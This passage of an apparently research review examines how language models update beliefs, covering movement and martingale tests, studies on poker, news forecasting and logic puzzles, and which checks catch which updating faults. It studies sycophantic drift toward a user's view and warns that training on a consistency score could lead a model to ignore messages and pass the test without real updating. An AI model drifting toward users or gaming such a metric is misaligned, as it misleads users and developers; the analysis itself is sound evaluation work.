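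Although the model learns little from bets, its belief updates were three to six times too large and almost unrelated to the evidence, with a correlation of about 0.06. Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size, whatever the strength of the evidence. The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%, which the researchers interpret as severe base-rate neglect.

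Random errors in the reported beliefs could produce much the same pattern. They would make the changes in belief look large and correlate less with the evidence. Measuring each belief twice would show how much of the movement was real. But noise that averages out wouldn't explain the low probability given to trash hands.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also tested Llama 3.1 70B, along with Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, but they looked for beliefs in the models' internal activity. From that activity, they trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict hidden facts such as how often an opponent chose each move. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' own statements. But over a long game, the decoded beliefs drifted from Bayesian updating and changed too little in response to new moves. The first and latest moves also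 influenced these beliefs more than the moves in between.

Llama 3.1 70B seems to react too strongly in poker and too weakly in repeated games, but both the tasks and the measurements differ. A probe extracts the most accurate information it can from the model's activity, whether or not the model uses it. In about 95% of games, acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual choices. A model could therefore do well on a movement test of its decoded beliefs and still make poor choices.

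### News and corrections

#### Revising forecasts

Updates on news are harder to evaluate than updates on coin flips because nobody knows the exact likelihood ratio of a news story. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the standard. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, has 1,613 pairs, each matching a question from the forecasting site Metaculus with a later news headline. A model forecasts the event as of the day the question opened, then sees the headline and forecasts again as of the headline's date. The researchers compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the average human forecast over the same period.

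The researchers tested six small models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, three of them ordinary and three with extra training on reasoning. The change between a model's two stated forecasts matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) in only 22% to 35% of cases. The reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts. When asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the 8B reasoning model matched the human direction 49% of the time, up from 34%. This suggests that small models can sometimes tell which way evidence points without changing their probabilities sensibly.

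Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence changed much too little. Their main measure of size doesn't establish this, because it squares the gap between the model's change and the human one, so a change that is too large scores the same as one that is too small by the same amount. The models also reported confidence on a ten-point scale, which hides small changes.

A smaller change might even have been correct, because the human forecasters could follow everything that happened between the two dates, while the model saw one headline chosen by an automatic search. If the crowd moved from 40% to 70% after a month of news, a model that had read only the last headline might be right to move less.

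The match rate fell from 35% to 32% for the 7B reasoning model and from 34% to 30% for the 8B one when they were given all the headlines from the period. The larger models became more likely to change their forecasts when the human forecast had stayed the same. The extra headlines seem to have added irrelevant changes rather than better-informed ones.

#### When to keep a belief and when to revise it

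*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles to avoid the problem of unknown evidence. A model gets a list of possible rules about three numbers, such as "the numbers are in ascending order" or "the sum is greater than 10". It then learns which triples fit the hidden rule, and after each one it lists the rules that remain possible.

Suppose the model learns that (3, 8, 1) doesn't fit. This eliminates "sum greater than 10", because the sum is 12, but leaves "ascending order". If a later message says that the triple does fit after all, the model should eliminate "ascending order" and restore "sum greater than 10". A second puzzle works the same way with faults in an electrical circuit. In both puzzles, a program can calculate the correct list of remaining possibilities at every turn.

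Xu and colleagues looked for three failures: getting the list wrong when new evidence only repeats information the model already has, getting it wrong after a correction, and changing a correct list because of an irrelevant remark. They then trained models by rewarding correct lists. The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5 9B before and after training on the same type of puzzle.

| Failure | Rules, before | Rules, after | Circuits, before | Circuits, after |
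|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when nothing has changed | 47% | 6% | 43% | 12% |
| Wrong after a correction | 60% | 8% | 63% | 16% |
| Misled by an irrelevant remark | 84% | 19% | 95% | 16% |

A puzzle counts as a failure in these rates if the model fails any of three attempts. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 60% would mean that about 26% of single attempts failed. In a pilot test with irrelevant remarks, the larger models GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus also had trouble, with error rates of 20% to 47%.

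Models handled corrections worse when the corrections came long after the original mistake. Telling models to track the valid evidence gave inconsistent results and sometimes made Qwen3.5 9B worse. Training worked much better and also made models more resistant to irrelevant remarks, even though the training examples contained none. Unlike the attempts to reduce sycophancy described earlier, this training improved both stability and responsiveness. However, evidence is clearly distinct from irrelevant remarks in the puzzles, which is often not the case in ordinary conversations. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much might ignore legitimate feedback.

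Their scores don't measure whether a belief moved too far or not far enough, because either error can make a list wrong. A researcher could run a movement test on the same puzzles by asking the model for the probability of each rule. The program could calculate the correct probabilities, so the researcher would know exactly how far each belief should have moved.

### What might decide the direction

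#### Weak and strong evidence

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Akke and colleagues state that language models do the same, and cite Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. But Bini and colleagues did not test this directly. They gave twelve older models ten classic questions about belief, on topics such as base-rate neglect and the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer most of the time on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five. Smaller and older models tended to do worse. Some of these questions are decades old, so larger models may also have memorized the answers during training.

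In another of their experiments, which is closer to the issue, models saw 40 past values of a quantity that tends to return to its average, then forecast the next ones. The smaller models acted as though deviations from the average lasted longer than they did, which gave the latest value too much weight. For example, if half of any deviation normally lasts until the next period and the latest value is 10 above average, the best forecast is 5 above, but these models might have forecast 8 above. The larger models were closer to the correct forecast.

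The latitude experiment offers better evidence on the effect of signal strength. Gemma 3 12B gave disagreement from an adviser who was right 60% of the time about six times its proper weight on the log-odds scale, and just under four times when the adviser was right 70% of the time. This multiple fell as the evidence got stronger, as it does in people, but the model overreacted in both cases. The nearly fixed updates in the poker study would also overweight weak evidence relative to strong evidence.

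The logic puzzles also fit this pattern. Models often failed to respond properly to corrections, which are conclusive in these puzzles, while remarks with no value as evidence changed their answers. The coin task fits less well, because a single flip is weak evidence and the smaller models reacted to it too little. No study described here measures belief movement in current models while varying the strength of evidence over a wide range, so it is uncertain how general the pattern is.

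#### Strength of the prior

The studies use "prior" to mean different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether models cling to their priors. In the chemistry tasks, the prior was mainly background knowledge, and it made little difference to how strongly models overreacted. In poker, it was how common each kind of hand is, and the model gave this too little weight. In the latitude experiment, it was the model's own first answer, and models stuck to that answer when they could see it.

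A model might neglect a statistic it is given, set aside its background knowledge when results arrive, and still defend a claim it has just written. If so, a test that uses only one of these kinds of prior could mislead readers about how the model treats the others. A fair comparison would start the same model from the same probability in each form, then show it identical evidence.

#### Source of the information

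The weight a model gives to evidence also depends on its source. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) had models play households and company bosses who revise their economic expectations. The models gave individual signals much more weight than signals about the whole economy. They also gave each signal less weight when several arrived together. That could be sensible if the signals overlap, since two reports of the same event shouldn't count twice. Fine-tuning reduced the models' biases but didn't remove them.

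In the logic puzzles, irrelevant remarks that appealed to authority caused the most errors, followed in most cases by remarks that agreed with the model's own answer. Remarks about time pressure or emotions had a smaller effect. None of the remarks changed the evidence, so a Bayesian who knew this would have ignored them.

Samanta and colleagues tested whether a model's judgment of a conflict changes when it is talking to a person involved. They used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model either read the facts in order or acted as an adviser to a simulated user who told the story in conversation. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when talking to the poster, especially early on. Larger models mostly lost this bias as more facts came out, while smaller ones tended to keep it.

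By the end of the conversation, the models' judgements were less accurate when the poster was at fault and more accurate when the poster wasn't, so their average accuracy hardly changed in most cases. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the bias. But the simulated user also rewrote the facts, and the models' sympathetic replies stayed in the conversation, so the bias could come from deference to the user, from the new wording or from the models' tendency to agree with what they have already written.

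## Errors the tests miss and checks that catch them

A model can weigh evidence badly and still have an average excess movement of zero. The movement test only detects whether beliefs tend to drift towards or away from one half, and several faults produce no such drift. Most of the cases below use the earlier example, in which a model is 80% sure of its answers and a user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. A Bayesian's confidence would fall to 66.7% after an objection and rise to 87.5% without one.

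### Ignored messages

A model that ignores every message passes the test. Augenblick and Rabin think this can be an advantage, since even a Bayesian may miss a message, though perhaps would not miss glaring evidence.

The tests miss this fault only if the model ignores objections and neutral replies to the same degree. If it ignores objections but correctly becomes more confident after neutral replies, its average belief rises to 84.8% and its excess movement is −0.029.

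A model can also pass the tests while failing to distinguish between messages. Suppose half of the user's objections to wrong answers include a calculation, but only a tenth of her objections to right answers do. Confidence should then fall to 28.6% after an objection with a calculation and to 78.3% after one without. A model that drops to 66.7% after both kinds gives too little weight to the calculation and too much to objections without one, but its average excess is still zero, even with the truth added to the end of the stream.

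A researcher can detect both faults by sorting the conversations by message and comparing the model's final confidence with how often it was right in each group. The model that ignores everything is 80% sure after either kind of message, but it is right 66.7% of the time after an objection and 87.5% of the time after a neutral reply. Sorting by message biased the earlier test because it selected for the change in belief that the message caused. It doesn't cause that bias here, because the model has already read the message when the correct answer is revealed.

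It also helps to report how often beliefs don't change at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analysed 7,200 trials of human–AI interaction and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs didn't change. People seemed to underreact on average, but among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, where 1 would mean full weight. An average that looks like underreaction can therefore combine nearly full updates with no updates, though looking only at the reports that changed can't show why the others didn't.

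### Updates from exactly one half

If a model is 50% sure of a claim and jumps to 95% whenever a user supports it, movement is 0.2025, uncertainty falls by 0.2025, and the excess is zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test would accept a dataset in which every belief moved from 50% to 75%, even though this violates the martingale property. The Martingale Score can't detect the error either, because its slope can't be calculated when every prior belief is the same.

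Starting slightly off one half hardly improves matters. A jump from 52% to 95% has an excess of −0.017, which looks like mild entrenchment.

If every user supports the claim, the average change of 45 points reveals the fault. If half of the users oppose it and the model drops to 5% for them, the average change is zero, so this test misses the fault. Adding the true answer as the final step in the belief sequence reveals the fault in both cases. If the users are right only half the time, that step has an average excess movement of 0.405.

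### Early and late errors that cancel

Betfair's prices moved too much early in a game and mostly too little near the end, so the overall figure looked almost rational. The same can happen in a conversation. Suppose a model gives early messages twice their proper weight and later messages half their proper weight. The early messages come from a user with the usual objection rates, and the later ones come from a better-informed user who objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. For simplicity, assume the model is correctly 80% sure before each message.

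| Messages | Weight | Average belief afterwards | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Double | 77.2% | +0.017 |
| Late | Half | 83.2% | −0.019 |

With equal numbers of early and late messages, the average excess is −0.001, which only a very large study could detect. Analysing the turns separately solves this problem, and it is valid because the turn number is known before the message arrives.

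### Beliefs that suit a different world

Suppose the model moves to 60% after an objection and to 91.25% otherwise. Objections occur in 36% of conversations, so its average belief is 0.36 × 60% + 0.64 × 91.25%, or 80%, which matches its starting belief, and it passes. But it gives both replies too much weight. Its beliefs would be correct for a user who objected to 72% of wrong answers and 27% of right ones. That user would also object in 36% of conversations, so checking the objection rate alone wouldn't catch the mistake.

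The error shows up when the true answer is added as the final step. After an objection, the model gives its answer a 60% probability, but the answer is right 66.7% of the time. After a neutral reply, the model gives it 91.25%, but it is right 87.5% of the time. The average excess movement in the final step is −0.013 after an objection and +0.031 after a neutral reply, and the weighted average is about +0.015.

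This works for a general reason. Let p be the model's belief before a message, q its belief afterwards, and c the correct belief after that message. The step to q has an excess of (2p − 1)(p − q), and the step to the truth has an average excess of (2q − 1)(q − c). If p is well calibrated, c averages p over all the messages, and the total simplifies to the average of

2(q − p)(q − c).

This value is positive when the model overshoots the correct belief, c, and negative when it stops short. It is correctly zero when the model's updated belief, q, equals c, but it is also zero when q equals the starting belief, p. Including the correct belief in the calculation therefore distinguishes overreaction from underreaction but still can't detect a model that never updates its belief.

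#### What a failed test can't prove

A model that fails the test might also be a perfect Bayesian with mistaken expectations. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) asks which patterns of belief could come from Bayes' rule if a person may hold any view about how messages arise. For a yes-or-no question, every pattern could, except one in which the person starts out completely certain and then changes her mind.

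For example, the caving model's belief goes to 40% after an objection and 87.5% otherwise. The model would be an ideal Bayesian if users objected to about 47% of wrong answers and 8% of right ones. Objections would then occur in 16% of conversations, and its beliefs would average 80%. The model fails because objections actually occur in 36% of conversations.

He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. But Molavi shows that the average later belief must equal the earlier one only if the person has correct beliefs about how often each message arrives. In a later version of the paper, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi doubts that Bayesian updating can be tested at all in many settings.

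Asking the model for forecasts can narrow down the explanation. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes work by Bohren and Hauser, who use people's predictions of their own future beliefs as extra data. In a separate branch of the conversation, a researcher could ask the caving model how likely the user is to object, how confident it would be if the user objected, and how confident it would be if the user didn't. If it answers 16%, 40% and 87.5%, its forecasts are consistent and its mistake is about users. If it answers 36%, 40% and 87.5%, it expects its own confidence to fall to 70% on average, which no belief about users can justify.

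The distinction between misjudging users and giving their objections the wrong weight may matter little for a model deployed to the public, because both produce bad advice. It matters more to a developer deciding what to fix.

### Steady drift towards the user's view

Suppose a user believes a claim, and the model's confidence in it rises by 10 points over the conversation for no good reason. How this affects the movement test depends entirely on the model's initial confidence.

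| Belief at the start | Belief at the end | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | −0.06 |
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | +0.06 |

The first model seems entrenched and the last one seems to overreact, although both have the same fault. The effects cancel out when the set of questions is balanced.

A better test for this fault uses the user's known leaning. Let L be 1 if the user believes the claim and −1 if she disbelieves it. The statistic is the average of

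L × (p′ − p).

All three rows of the table then score 0.10. A Bayesian scores zero for the same reason as in the movement test. L is fixed before the message arrives, and the change in belief averages zero whatever the Bayesian already knows.

That argument requires the model to know the user's leaning before the first reading. In the 80% example, the user reveals her view only in her reply. A Bayesian moves 13.3 points towards a user who objects and, if a neutral reply counts as agreement, 7.5 points towards one who doesn't. A model with no fault would therefore score 0.096. To avoid this, the user should state her view before the first reading, and the researcher should apply the test to the turns after it. The test then measures drift after the model's initial response to the user. The source swap described earlier can measure the initial response itself.

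A model can get a positive score without being sycophantic. If it gives a well-informed user's opinion too little weight at first, later evidence will tend to support her, and the model's belief will rightly move toward her view. The researcher can prevent this by choosing the user's view with a coin toss and telling the model so. The view then provides no evidence, so the model's movement toward it should average zero, even when the model first sees it.

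In a footnote, Augenblick and Rabin mention a similar test that multiplies each change in belief by the distance between the current belief and a fixed point. If the fixed point is a user's view of 100%, a rise from 20% counts four times as much as an equal rise from 80%. They expect such a test to be better at detecting motivated beliefs, but it requires knowing what the person wants to believe. This is easy when testing for sycophancy towards a user who has stated her view.

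The simpler version with L isn't biased by measurement noise, because no reading is multiplied by itself. It is also fairly sensitive. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 200 turns are enough to detect a drift of 2 points per turn with 80% power.

### What other checks add

#### Calibration

A calibration check compares each belief with the outcome but not with the previous belief, so a model that reports only what the latest message implies can be well calibrated even if its beliefs keep jumping back and forth. The movement test catches this. Augenblick and Rabin describe a real case, the Fangraphs baseball algorithm, which is well calibrated but fails their test.

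Calibration can reveal poor starting beliefs that the movement test misses. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who updated correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%. With 100 belief streams, the movement test rejected them in only 6% of samples, while a test of whether the average change in belief was zero rejected them in 52%.

Calibration should be measured separately at each turn. In the trivia test by Zhang and colleagues, the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities was 26.4 points after persuasion but only 9.4 points across all turns combined, probably because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

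#### Accuracy

Accuracy scores detect bad updating but don't show whether the model updates too much or too little. In the 80% example, the average Brier score after the user's reply is 0.1525 for the model that overweights both replies and 0.1526 for one that gives them half their proper weight. The movement test with the truth added gives +0.015 for the first and −0.005 for the second.

The differences in accuracy are also small. A Bayesian scores 0.150 and a model that ignores the user scores 0.160, so a researcher who didn't know the Bayesian's score might think either was doing well.

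#### Correlation between changes

A Bayesian's successive changes in belief are uncorrelated, while a model that overshoots tends to reverse direction later. For the model that moves to 60% or 91.25%, the product of the change after the user's reply and the change when the truth arrives averages −0.0075. Detecting this negative correlation takes about 570 conversations, compared with about 1,900 for the movement test with the truth added. Augenblick and Rabin also expect correlation tests to do better when people overreact briefly and then correct themselves, though the movement test was better at finding the biases they simulated.

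Standard correlation tests are unreliable for beliefs. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 streams, the simplest version wrongly rejected perfect Bayesians 67% of the time. The standard formulas assume constant variation, but beliefs near certainty usually change less than beliefs near one half. Formulas that allow for unequal variation mostly fixed the problem.

Correlation also depends on how often the researcher measures the model's belief. If a model overreacts and then takes three turns to recover, the correlation between neighbouring changes may be weak. The researcher can use the movement test without assuming when the recovery happens.

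#### An exact or approximate posterior

Comparing each belief with an exact posterior would catch every fault described here, but it requires a task with known probabilities, such as coin flips.

For news, Yuan and colleagues used changes in the average human forecast instead. They argue that averaging removes individual quirks, and that the direction of a crowd's update is informative even when its probabilities are somewhat off. But Augenblick and Rabin found that the forecasts of the individuals they studied moved about 20% too much. Averaging may remove some of that excess movement, but ideally a crowd's forecast should pass the movement test before it is used to judge a model.

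#### Which checks catch which faults

The table assumes plenty of data, accurate readings, and well-calibrated starting beliefs. The two rows about the user's view also assume that this view provides no evidence.

| Fault | Movement test | Movement test with truth added | User's leaning | Calibration, split by message | Correlation of changes, with truth added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every message | No | No | No | Yes | No |
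| Jumps from 50% to the user's view | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overreacts early, underreacts late | If split by turn | If split by turn | No | Yes | If split by turn |
| Overweights both replies (60% and 91.25%) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drifts slowly towards the user's view | Depends on the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakly |
| Counts only the latest message | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

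On its own, the movement test reliably catches only the last fault. Calibration misses that fault, so the two checks complement each other well. But calibration and the versions of the test that add the truth need an answer key, which moral questions and unsettled forecasts lack. For those, the user's leaning is the most useful addition to the test.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

He et al. apply the martingale property to models that reason without receiving new evidence. One might object that the property is meant for an ideal reasoner who sees every consequence of her beliefs at once. Real reasoners can learn a lot by thinking. For example, someone asked whether 391 is prime may reasonably say "probably" and then work out that it is 17 × 23.

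Even so, she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. Suppose she is 40% sure that some other number is prime and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is divisible by 7. If she divides and finds that it is, her belief falls to zero. If it isn't, her belief rises to 44.4%. The average, weighted by probability, is still 40%, just as it would be if someone else had told her the result.

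*Logical Induction* (2016) proves a version of this for a reasoner with limited computing time. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and revises those probabilities as proofs arrive and as it computes for longer. The paper's "No Expected Net Update" theorem states roughly that the reasoner's current beliefs match what it expects to believe later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that such a reasoner doesn't expect its future beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction. These guarantees hold in the long run, so they don't rule out predictable changes early on.

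The prediction also has to use information the reasoner could easily have used herself. An observer who knows that 391 is 17 × 23 can predict which way her belief will move, but that doesn't make her irrational. The Martingale Score predicts changes from the model's current belief, which seems fair because the model has just expressed it.

A predictable change in a language model's beliefs reveals something that can be improved, even if it isn't a failure of reasoning. The model's weights are usually fixed after training, so it may never be able to detect that its 60% beliefs tend to become 66% after more thought. But its developers can detect this, and if the later beliefs are also more accurate, they can correct the first answers without waiting for the model to think.

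### Training a model to score zero

He et al. suggest using the Martingale Score as a training objective. But a model could also get a slope of zero by ignoring every message, which is much easier to learn than weighing each message correctly. Ignoring every message also passes the movement test. A model that answers 50% to every question would pass even when the truth is added as the final belief, because movement and uncertainty reduction would both be 0.25.

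Training might push a model towards ignoring messages even if it gives them some weight at first. Suppose a model gives each message a third of its proper weight, so that its confidence goes from 80% to 76% after an objection and to 83% otherwise. With the truth added, its excess is about −0.004. The formula 2(q − p)(q − c) is most negative when q is halfway between the starting belief and the correct one, and this model hasn't reached halfway. Small changes that bring the excess closer to zero would therefore move both beliefs back towards 80%.

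The fine-tuning by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, had a related objective. They found that reducing violations of the martingale property doesn't steadily improve calibration, and they describe the property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning. On TinyMMLU, with one seed answer, their fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 59.2% to 62.3%, but it also raised the model's average log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, from 1.05 to 2.21. The log loss was higher still, at 5.49, when the model was asked directly.

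Adding an accuracy reward would help, because the correct belief gives the best expected Brier score. In the 80% example, however, a model that ignores the user scores only 0.01 worse than a Bayesian, and a strong reward for a zero score on the movement test could outweigh that difference. It seems safer to train on accuracy alone and use the movement test afterwards as an independent check. He et al. similarly propose checking whether training on the Martingale Score also improves the Brier score. Neither approach works for questions without known answers, where training on consistency is most tempting and a model that ignores the user would be hardest to spot.
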